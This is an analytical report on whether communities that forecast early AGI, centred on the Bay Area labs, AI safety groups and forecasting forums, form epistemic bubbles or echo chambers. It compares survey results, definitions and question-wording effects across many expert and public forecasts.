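# Echo chambers, epistemic bubbles and group polarization in AI timeline communities

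## The communities, their forecasts and the bubble charge

An AI timeline is a person's forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. People who build advanced AI in and around San Francisco, along with many of the researchers who study its dangers, tend to name earlier dates than other experts. Critics say these people live in a bubble and have persuaded one another to expect AI soon. Social epistemology, the study of how groups form beliefs, has several accounts of what such a bubble could be, and their predictions differ. There may also be no bubble, since people who expect AI soon may have moved to the same place, or they may know something that others don't.

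### What a timeline states

A careful timeline is a set of probabilities over years. Suppose a forecaster gives artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Her median year, the year by which she gives AGI a 50% chance, is 2040, and her friends will say she has a 2040 timeline. But she may well plan around the 20% chance of AGI by 2030. For a group, the median year is the middle of its members' answers.

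AGI roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but the imprecision of this definition causes a good deal of trouble. In a talk in April 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, defined AGI as a system "as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker, politician" (Music Business Worldwide, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt*). That autumn, on stage in Saudi Arabia, he called it the human level of intelligence (Moonshots Podcast, *moonshots ep206 eric schmidt feifei li superintelligence transcript*, 2025). A machine could easily meet the second definition without meeting the first.

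The effect on dates is mechanical. Any system that meets the demanding definition also meets the loose one, so for every year t:

P(demanding AGI by t) ≤ P(loose AGI by t)

A consistent forecaster's median year for the demanding version therefore cannot come before her median year for the loose one. Two people could agree on which machines will be built and when, and still give dates a decade apart because they use the word for different machines.

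Other terms have the same problem. Schmidt defines superintelligence as intelligence beyond that of all humans put together. Fortune (2025) compared this with the definition of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which requires only that a system greatly outperform humans in virtually every domain. Transformative AI is a third target. The *Digitalist Papers*, a Stanford essay collection, defines it as AI that brings an economic change comparable to the Industrial Revolution, but faster. Wladawsky-Berger (2026), summarising that collection, repeats its list of forecasts by laboratory heads in 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a system with all human cognitive capabilities was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said "powerful AI" was two to three years away. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood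 it", but gave no date in the quoted remark. The three men were forecasting different things, so these statements can't be used to rank them by optimism.

A change in definition can reverse an answer even as the technology advances. Recursive self-improvement is the stage at which AI systems improve themselves. In April 2025 Schmidt said this was already happening, based on AI companies' reports that machines wrote 10% to 20% of their research code. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* reported that in December he told a Harvard audience it was "not true today". By then he had begun to use the phrase for systems that learn without anyone telling them to.

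Some disagreements about timelines are partly about words, but not all are. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two researchers how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo said more than 50%, and Ege Erdil said around 20%. Both were forecasting the same event by the same deadline, so the gap is real. Yet they agreed that it was not huge and that even the lower figure called for a serious plan. Their disagreement looks much wider from their headline dates, since Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Part of that 13-year gap exists because the dates are for different milestones.

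### Who makes up the communities

In this report, a timeline community is a group whose members regularly discuss AI timelines and make plans based on them. Four kinds matter most.

The first community is the staff of the leading AI laboratories. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London and has a large presence in the Bay Area.

Organisations that work on AI safety surround the laboratories. Several have offices in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco, including METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control systems that might not cooperate. London has another cluster, centred on the UK government's AI Security Institute.

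Much of the argument about when advanced AI will arrive takes place on two online forums. LessWrong grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on human rationality, and its users have discussed the risks of advanced AI since it began in 2009. The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement whose members use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good, and many of them have concluded that AI is the area where they can do it.

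Finally, some people forecast as a job or a serious hobby. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter probabilities and receive a score once the answer is known. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists as well as superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI collects data on trends in computing and AI, and the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, writes detailed future scenarios.

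These groups overlap heavily. Kokotajlo, for example, belongs to all four: he worked at OpenAI before he started his forecasting group, he works on AI safety, and he has posted on LessWrong for years. If laboratory staff, safety researchers, forum members and forecasters all expect AGI early, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than four independent forecasts would be.

Where people live doesn't determine membership either. A LessWrong reader in Warsaw may hear Bay Area arguments daily, while some people in Silicon Valley are unpersuaded by them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who runs the company World Labs, shared the stage with Schmidt in Saudi Arabia and described herself as less bullish than a typical Silicon Valley person. When the host, Peter Diamandis, suggested that AI might be able to solve everything within five years, she disagreed and said they should bet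 on it.

### Schmidt's "San Francisco Consensus"

Schmidt gave the outlook of these communities its best-known label, the San Francisco Consensus. He used it at the AI+ Biotechnology Summit, held in the second week of April 2025 according to *Episode 75* (2025) from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the think tank he chairs. He said he called it that because "everyone who believes this is in San Francisco". It was partly a joke, as Al-Sibai noted in *Former Google CEO Warns That AI Is About to Escape Human Control*.

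By December Schmidt had written it up as an essay, *The San Francisco Consensus*, for the second volume of the *Digitalist Papers* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2025). He writes that most of the people who lead AI development believe that ever-larger models will keep driving rapid progress, that superintelligence is a few years off, and that it will bring enormous benefits. In his talks he gives the dangers more room. RealClearBooks' *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026) cites his image of the "eye of the needle", a passage that humanity has to get through without killing itself on the way to the promised land.

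At Diamandis's Abundance Summit in March 2026, Schmidt explained the name again, saying that "everyone in San Francisco believes this — everyone I know, anyway" (The Singju Post, 2026). In 2025 he had said the converse, that everyone who believes it is in San Francisco. Neither claim is literally true. Hassabis works in London, and Schmidt's own essay grants that the view is far from universal in Silicon Valley, where some leading thinkers doubt that today's language models lead to AGI at all. The essay adds that Europeans tend to be more sceptical, and that China has paid less attention to AGI than to practical uses. Schmidt's qualifier, "everyone I know, anyway", is accurate, but it limits the claim to the acquaintances of one very well-connected investor.

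The dates he has attached to the consensus need the same care, because they refer to different events on different occasions. His July 2025 forecast comes from *Eric Schmidt’s San Francisco Consensus about the impact of artificial intelligence*, Sadki's (2025) blog report of a speech in Paris. His December forecast comes from The Sociable's *‘I hope AI becomes a new religion because I benefit’* (2025), which quotes his Harvard talk word for word. The calendar years below were calculated by adding the number of years he gave to the date of each talk.

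| Occasion | Event | Time away | Calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, biotechnology summit | AGI, at the level of the smartest people in every field | 3 to 5 years | 2028 to 2030 | Music Business Worldwide |
| The same talk | Superintelligence | Within 6 years | By 2031 | Al-Sibai |
| July 2025, Paris | "The entire world will change" | 2 to 6 years, average 3 | 2027 to 2031 | Sadki |
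| Autumn 2025, Saudi Arabia | Superintelligence | 3 to 4 years | 2028 to 2029 | Moonshots Podcast |
| December 2025, Harvard | Recursive self-improvement | 2 years | 2027 | The Sociable |
| December 2025, essay | Superintelligence | 2 to 5 years | 2027 to 2030 | Wladawsky-Berger |
| March 2026, Abundance Summit | Superintelligence | 2 to 3 years | 2028 to 2029 | The Singju Post |

The San Francisco view's date for superintelligence moved earlier after April 2025, though the April figure was an outer limit, and then stayed at about 2028 to 2029 from that autumn to the following March. The third column appears to show a larger change, from as much as six years to as little as two, because its figures are not all for the same event.

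Schmidt's own timelines are usually longer than those of the people he describes. RAISE Summit's *Eric Schmidt*, the organiser's page for the Paris speech, puts his estimate at about six years and theirs at three. At Harvard he said that he doubled their two years to four. In Saudi Arabia he said only that superintelligence would take longer than the consensus view and would probably need another algorithmic breakthrough. His testimony is a useful sketch of what a circle of influential people believe, but it isn't a survey and can't show how widely their belief is shared or how far it differs from what other experts think.

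### Three questions in one word

Critics have voiced this suspicion in print. Sadki raises the possibility that the optimism reflects "the echo chamber of Sand Hill Road", the street in Menlo Park where many venture capital firms are based. Al-Sibai suggests that the six-year date for superintelligence could be a Silicon Valley mirage. The *Digitalist Papers* editors make the milder and broader complaint that the whole debate over AI's economic future takes place within communities of like-minded people.

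A person who says "bubble" is usually claiming that beliefs differ between groups, that the difference has a particular cause, and that the belief is wrong. A survey can check the first claim if it gives everyone the same definition. Schmidt distinguished the first claim from the third in Paris, when he said that it is true that "we agree" but "not necessarily true that the consensus is true". Critics often infer that a belief is false because it has a bad cause, but these are also separate claims.

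A belief that spread through a terrible process may still be true, so we can't infer from the process that it is false. The people of a town might all believe that the old bridge is unsafe because a popular shopkeeper said so, when he had only dreamt it and nobody had looked at the bridge. If an engineer then inspects the bridge and finds a cracked beam, their belief was true all along.

What the discovery of a bad process does is remove a reason for belief. Some invented numbers show how much. A reader gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and then learns that nearly everyone at the laboratories expects it. She reckons there is a 90% chance that they would all say so if AGI really were coming by 2030, and a 30% chance that they would say so if it weren't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, she should move to

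(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

Later she finds out that laboratory staff copy one another and would have agreed on 2030 with 90% probability either way. Replacing the 0.3 with 0.9 makes their testimony uninformative, so she returns to 20%. To go down to 5%, she would need evidence about AI itself, or about how such forecasts have turned out before. Sadki hints at that kind of evidence when he recalls that Silicon Valley has been predicting imminent breakthroughs in AI for decades. Schmidt's essay does too, with its admission that many in the Valley were too hopeful about the social effects of the internet.

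Unlike the townspeople, whose opinion could not crack the beam, people with short timelines can affect what they predict, because they also direct money and talent towards making it happen. Sadki calls the belief self-fulfilling, which seems too strong, since money can buy data centres more reliably than the breakthrough that Schmidt thinks is missing. Still, even if people formed the belief for bad reasons, acting on it could make the AI they predict arrive somewhat sooner.

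### Six explanations and how to tell them apart

Four social mechanisms could produce unusually early dates in a community. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen drew the distinction between the first two, the epistemic bubble and the echo chamber. The last two rows of the table give rival explanations, which don't involve members persuading one another.

| Explanation | How it would produce early dates | Observation that would tell it from the rest |
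|---|---|---|
| Epistemic bubble | Relevant outside voices are missing from what members read and hear, often by accident. | Members move to later dates once they meet the missing arguments. |
| Echo chamber | Members have come to distrust outsiders, so hearing them does not help. | An argument moves members when an insider makes it, and the same argument fails when an outsider does. |
| Information cascade | People follow forecasts that others have already announced and ignore their own evidence. | Private answers, given before anyone sees the others, vary far more than public ones, and later public answers track whichever came first. |
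| Group polarization | Discussion among people who already lean towards early dates pushes them further that way. | The group's average date is earlier after a discussion than before it, with no comparable shift in similar people who did not take part. |
| Selection | People who already expect AGI soon are the ones who join, stay or answer the survey. | Members held early dates before they arrived and kept them unchanged afterwards. |
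| Better evidence | Insiders see unreleased systems and fresh results before anyone else. | Insiders' past forecasts proved more accurate, and outsiders who receive the same information move to earlier dates. |

In the first and last rows, which mirror each other, one side lacks information that the other has. The test in both cases is to share it and see who changes their view. Everything in the table can apply to late forecasts as well as early ones. For example, a university department where nobody has tried a current AI system could be an epistemic bubble with very long timelines.

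The main practical difficulty is that several of these explanations may hold for the same person. For example, a programmer who expects AGI in 2032 moves to Berkeley for that reason. She joins a laboratory, works with a model that the public has not seen, and spends a year having lunch with colleagues who expect AGI sooner than she does. Her forecast is now 2029. Selection explains why someone with an early forecast works at the laboratory, but the three-year change could come from the model, the lunches or both. To separate these two effects, a researcher would need her forecasts from before she saw the model, just after, and at the end of the year, along with forecasts from colleagues who saw the same model but did not join the lunches.

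## How much forecasts differ between groups and places

In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave their dates for AGI, with a median of 2033. Two months later, a large panel of AI experts gave a median of 2050 on a question about AGI. Because the two groups answered different questions, we need to work out how much of the 17-year gap is real disagreement before treating it as evidence of a bubble.

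### Recent surveys side by side

The 59 attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. They gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counted once someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers, even if nobody used them. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and all of them between 2027 and 2045. People who expect AGI late are less likely to become AI safety leaders, which makes the median earlier.

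The larger group was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

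Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its latest results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, they forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for 2042 and the automation of every occupation for 2098. HLMI is the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Only 10% of the people invited replied. The survey team thinks that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where the team found the people it invited.

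Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum voted in *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* in late 2025. Their median answer was 2035, but the options jumped from 2032 to 2035, and the organiser estimated that a continuous scale would have given about 2034. For comparison, the organiser cited a 2023 survey of LessWrong readers with a median of 2030. One commenter on the forum, however, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at well under 1 in 10,000.

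Two newer surveys reached people outside these communities. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security*. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (in Romanian). Of these, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years.

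| Who answered | When | What has to arrive | Year with a 50% chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong readers | 2023 | AGI, in a question close to the Effective Altruism Forum's | 2030 | *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* |
| 103 authors of AI papers | October 2026 | AI that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031 | Playtech |
| 111 national security practitioners | April to July 2026 | AGI | 2032 ("best guess") | Institute for Security and Technology |
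| 59 AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of roles, physical ones included | 2033 | Summit on Existential Security |
| Effective Altruism Forum readers | Late 2025 | AI able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans now do | 2035 | *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* |
| AI researchers, from a sample of 1,580 | December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | Portfolio |
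| The same survey | December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 | Portfolio |
| LEAP superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2047, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts | April to May 2026 | Majority of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |

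### How much of the gap is wording

The oddest feature of the LEAP question is its condition. The experts' 2050 assumes that a majority of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that only an 80% chance. A Summit attendee who says 2033 assumes nothing of the kind. To put the two on the same footing, we have to multiply:

P(agreement by year t) = 0.8 × P(agreement by year t, given agreement before 2100)

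The left side reaches 50% when the conditional probability on the right reaches 62.5%. The median expert gives 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so linear interpolation puts 62.5% in 2057 or 2058. This estimate is rough, since it also combines medians from separate questions, but removing the condition clearly makes the experts' date later. The gap with the Summit grows from 17 years to about 24.

The need for a majority to agree could have the opposite effect, because AGI might exist for some years before half of a large panel accepts that it does. Panellists who allowed for this delay will have given later dates than they would for AGI itself, but nobody knows how many years they added. Commenters on the forum post *Introducing LEAP* argued over the use of such questions, in which panellists forecast what the panel will say.

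The definitions differ as well. LEAP panellists had to imagine a commercially available system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is harder than the Summit's target in that it covers every such occupation and sets a higher standard of work, but easier in that it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than the person. One Summit attendee said that their dates would have been one to three years earlier for computer jobs alone. A system could pass either test and fail the other, so the definitions alone don't settle which should be met first. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's report gives a third definition, in which AI has to beat the top human performance.

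The best evidence that question wording can move a forecast by 20 years or more comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). This 2023 edition of the AI Impacts survey randomly assigned different versions of its questions to 2,778 researchers. Those asked when machines would beat people at every task gave 2047, while those asked when machines could take over every occupation gave 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possibility they raise is that people asked about occupations had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers first, and these concrete examples may have made full automation feel further off.

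This matters for the Summit because its organisers copied the wording of the occupations question almost exactly but relaxed "all" to "more than 90%". The Summit median is nine years earlier than the date researchers gave for tasks in December 2024 and 65 years earlier than the date they gave for occupations. Part of the 65-year gap must come from the Summit question not requiring the last tenth of jobs, but there is no way to tell how much.

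The form of the question also has a large effect. In 2023, half of the researchers received fixed probabilities and supplied years, while the other half received fixed years and supplied probabilities. The first group reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years and the second in 34. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight, fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The Summit organisers used only the first form, which produces earlier dates. If the two forms differed in the same proportion in December 2024 as in 2023, the researchers who supplied years would have reached 50% in about 2037. That estimate is four years from the Summit median, and it uses a stricter definition and answers that are 14 months older.

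The gap between AI safety leaders and researchers who publish at conferences could be a few years or several decades, depending on a difference in question wording that most people would barely notice. The gap between the Summit and LEAP's experts is better supported. Both groups answered in the first half of 2026, both gave years, and the condition in LEAP's question makes the gap look smaller than it is. Only a huge wording effect could remove it, but the AI Impacts surveys show that huge wording effects exist, so the exact figure of 17 years means little.

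### The same question put to everyone

Surveys in which different groups answer the same question avoid these problems. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey of the company's employees and US adults, is the closest example for laboratory staff. In it, 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff also think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. The comparison about work is weaker because the two groups were forecasting the automation of different jobs. But both were considering the same Nobel-level discovery, and a difference of 52 percentage points is hard to explain by wording.

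However, this comparison is with the general public, most of whom don't follow AI research, while critics of the San Francisco outlook usually compare it with the views of other experts. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, some from laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and some from universities. The researchers disagreed about timelines, and the academics were more sceptical that automated AI research would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few for a useful median. Some of the academics worked at Berkeley and Stanford, so part of this divide may exist within the Bay Area.

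No divide of this kind was visible in 2019, when Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 289 researchers who had published at two leading conferences (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Neither working at a university nor being familiar with AI safety predicted who would forecast early dates. The divide may have opened since then, or a sample of that size, in which "industry" meant any company, may have included too few people from the leading laboratories to reveal it.

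LEAP's three groups also answer identical questions, and the superforecasters, few of whom work in AI, expect slightly faster progress than the experts. One question was about a METR benchmark that measures how long the software tasks AI can complete would take a human. The median superforecaster expected an AI that succeeds at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, then a few months away, all three groups gave nearly the same answer, between 3 and 3.5 hours.

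Medians also hide how much the experts disagree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 LEAP question about the chance that by 2040 AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics. One quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter said 30%. Researchers may not realise how wide the range is. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers' dates for HLMI varied enormously, but only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about it.

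### Outsiders who expect AGI early

In 2018, the American public expected AGI sooner than AI researchers had. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a survey of 2,000 US adults, who estimated the chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answer was 54% by 2028. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the answers using the method AI Impacts had used for researchers, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

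*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) found a similar result. In early 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked the same question of 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and readers of a news story about a poker-playing AI. The median answer was 2061 among the AI experts and 2039 among the readers.

Zhang and Dafoe's definition was looser than the one the researchers had seen, which explains some of the 35-year gap. Zhang and Dafoe doubt that it explains much, because they say the public answered the researchers' version in a pilot study and still gave early dates. But the definition they print for the pilot is a computer with the intelligence of an average human being, which is looser still, so the pilot doesn't support their case. The form of the question can't explain the gap, because they fixed the years and asked for probabilities,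 and researchers give later dates when asked that way. A simpler explanation is that people who have never thought about the matter may mean little more than "maybe" when they give a 54% chance.

The national security practitioners' forecasts are harder to dismiss because they come from senior officials outside the laboratories. Yet they are close to those of the AI safety leaders, who are supposed to be in the bubble. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) covers a group that included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council. Almost half had served in the Defense Department and about a third in the State Department. Their median best guess for AGI was 2032, a year earlier than the safety leaders', and the median respondent was 90% confident that it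 would arrive by 2040. The Institute for Security and Technology's summary gives these dates without defining AGI, so the one-year difference means nothing.

However, 93% of the 111 respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, supported the survey and was a partner in it. Many respondents may have heard the same arguments or read the same news as the Summit attendees. Respondents began answering just after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that drew a lot of attention for its hacking ability.

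The Cybernews poll got early dates from people who write AI papers, the same broad population from which AI Impacts got 2042. The poll is weak evidence, because it had only 103 respondents and defined AGI so loosely that more than a fifth of them thought it had already arrived. About two thirds of the respondents said that AGI exists or is at most five years away, and 52.4% said that it needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must, curiously, believe both.

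Late dates are typical of researchers at academic conferences and of LEAP's experts and superforecasters. An explanation of the gap has to account for these groups' late forecasts, the early forecasts of laboratory staff and safety leaders, and the 111 officials who agree with the early group.

### Regions and cities

The best-known geographical result comes from a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Together, the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. Asian researchers expected it in 30 years and North Americans in 74. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). Neither seniority nor number of citations made any difference.

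As with LEAP's groups, the disagreement was mostly about the distant future. Asians and North Americans gave almost the same date for the automation of truck driving, a little over ten years away, but their dates for the automation of every occupation were 64 years apart. Europeans, not Asians, gave the earliest date for the automation of AI research, at 80 years, compared with 109 for Asians and 124 for North Americans.

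This survey counted people as Asian if they took their first degree in Asia. Many had since left, and a graduate of a Beijing university who worked in San Francisco still counted as Asian. The result is therefore about where researchers come from, and it doesn't show how living in a place affects their forecasts.

Later surveys found the same split, but less clearly. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues again found shorter timelines among researchers with Asian degrees than among those with North American ones. They put the difference at 49%, but their regression uses the logarithm of the number of years, so it implies a difference of about 38%. They also warn that the result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made, so it could be chance. In 2023 researchers with Asian degrees expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those with degrees from all other regions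 combined. That is a quarter of the 2016 gap, but the 2016 comparison was only with researchers with North American degrees, so the gap may not have shrunk as much as it seems.

In the 2016 survey, researchers educated in North America gave the latest dates of all, and researchers educated in China gave some of the earliest. None of this fits well with the idea that early dates spread outwards from California. Schmidt's remark that China has paid less attention to AGI than to practical uses may be true of its companies and government, but it doesn't describe what Chinese-educated researchers in that survey expected.

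*The Bay Area Stands Alone on AI* (Klaus and Baldassare, 2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, discusses a survey of Californians from the summer of 2025. More than half of the Bay Area's employed residents said that AI had changed their career path or focus, or was making them think about their job prospects. Elsewhere in the state, most said it had not affected their careers or plans. Bay Area workers were also more likely to use AI every day and to say that it made them more productive. They worried more than other Californians about bias, harmful content and made-up information in AI output.

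This survey measured use and attitudes, but not timelines. Bay Area residents were less likely than other Californians to think that AI will lead to fewer jobs. In the Anthropic study, both staff and US workers who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. If most people in the Bay Area believed that AGI was three years away, they would probably be gloomier about jobs than the rest of the state, so the San Francisco view may be confined to a fairly small professional circle. This is only an inference, because a person can expect AGI soon and also expect it to create plenty of work.

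None of these surveys compares timelines by city or follows people before and after a move to the Bay Area. We therefore can't say whether an engineer at a San Francisco laboratory expects AGI sooner than an engineer with the same job in London, or whether moving to San Francisco changes people's forecasts. The Anthropic figures don't help, because they separate people by employer, and employers could differ even if the city had no influence. A company with offices in several cities could compare them by asking all its staff for their median year for AGI and sorting the answers by office. To measure the effect of moving, it would also need forecasts from before and after the move, and from recruits who took similar jobs elsewhere.

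## Epistemic bubbles and unheard outside views

A careful reasoner can reach an extreme view if she never hears most of the arguments on one side. Nguyen (2018), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, bases his account of epistemic bubbles on this possibility. He describes a bubble as having poor coverage of relevant sources, which can happen without anyone lying or reasoning badly. If the short timelines at Bay Area laboratories come from a bubble, hearing from outsiders should change people's estimates there.

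### How a bubble forms

Nguyen takes the idea of coverage from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. A network has good coverage if the relevant testimony from across the wider community reaches its members, and reliable sources are not enough to ensure this. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, trustworthy professors of aesthetics. He would know a lot about opera and ballet, but he might miss what was happening in rap, or that his country was sliding into fascism.

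Most epistemic bubbles start with harmless habits. People tend to like those who resemble them, and people who resemble one another have often missed the same things. This becomes a problem when they rely on their friends for information, because they didn't choose them for that purpose. As Nguyen puts it, "Friends make for good parties, but poor information networks." He says bubbles can also form through physical sorting, such as moving to a neighbourhood of like-minded people, and through filtering by others, such as state censors or search engines that tailor their results to each user.

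An AI engineer in Berkeley could easily end up with a network like this. She has lunch with the people at the nearest desks, follows colleagues online because they are funny, and then relies on both groups to tell her whether AGI is close.

A bubble can also make its members too confident, because they keep hearing their own view repeated. Agreement normally deserves some weight, but only if it adds information. Nguyen borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which a person looks through a stack of identical newspapers and treats each copy as further evidence for the headline. Agreement can be nearly worthless even when people reached their views independently. If Nguyen believed that the Paleo diet was best and chose people to trust because they believed it too, his choice would guarantee that they agreed with him. An AI company that hired only people with short timelines would learn equally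 little from polling its staff about timelines.

He doesn't dismiss all second-hand agreement. Most scientists have not analysed the climate data themselves, but they have good reasons to trust the climate specialists who have, so their agreement about climate change still counts as evidence.

Exposure to the missing sources should cure a bubble because nobody has discredited them. Unlike someone who has learned to distrust outsiders, a member who finally meets an outsider's argument can weigh it as she would weigh a friend's.

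### Ten arguments

Suppose there are ten independent arguments about whether AGI will arrive by a certain year, six for and four against. Each one shifts the odds by a factor of 2. A forecaster who starts at even odds and hears all ten ends up at

2^6 / 2^4 = 4, or 4 to 1, which is 80%

Her equally clever colleague works at a company where all six arguments for early AGI circulate, but only one of the four against. He ends up at

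2^6 / 2^1 = 32, or 32 to 1, which is 97%

He has reasoned correctly from the arguments he has. When someone tells him the other three, he halves his odds three times and arrives at 4 to 1, or 80%.

The same thing can happen to an outsider. Someone who has heard all four arguments against early AGI and only one for it has odds of 2 to 16, or about 11%. Hearing the five missing arguments raises her forecast to 80% as well. So if missing arguments explain the whole disagreement, a full exchange should bring both sides to the same forecast.

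That prediction assumes that everyone gives each argument the same weight. Suppose one person has heard all ten but thinks each of the four arguments against early AGI deserves a factor of only 1.2. His odds are 64 / 1.2^4, or about 31 to 1, which is again 97%. Another person has also heard all ten, but she counted three of the arguments for early AGI twice because she heard each from two colleagues. Her odds are 2^9 / 2^4, or 32 to 1. A survey would record 97% for both of them and for the colleague who is missing three arguments, but new arguments from outside would help only that colleague.

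### Who works with whom

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller, is the largest measurement of the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which here means research on present harms such as biased or unaccountable systems. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They left out authors with only one paper, classed the rest by the keywords in their papers, and found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within one field.

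This figure probably overstates the divide. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% were "mixed", meaning their papers matched keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller also report separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, and the three percentages are exactly consistent with one another if they exclude ties to mixed authors. If so, the headline figure leaves out the half of the authors who were most likely to connect the two groups.

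Their other results suggest a milder separation. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the division between safety and ethics.

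Even a perfect count of co-authors couldn't show that people are in a bubble about timelines. Two researchers can read each other for years without writing a paper together, and Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured partnership, not intellectual exchange. They also didn't ask anyone for a forecast. A robustness specialist who expects AGI in 2080 could count as a safety researcher, so sorting researchers into safety and ethics doesn't sort them by timeline. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, and much of the argument about timelines takes place on forums.

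Ahmed and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at those places in a study of the field's culture. They describe a community that maintains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Their typical member is a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job building language models and keeps reading safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. She gets her friends, career advice and reading from one network, which is the arrangement that worries Nguyen. However, Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study parallel communities in any depth, and a young economist might also get her friends, job and reading from one network. The researchers also point out that members of the AI safety community spread out across industry, universities and policy organisations, where they presumably meet people who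 disagree with them.

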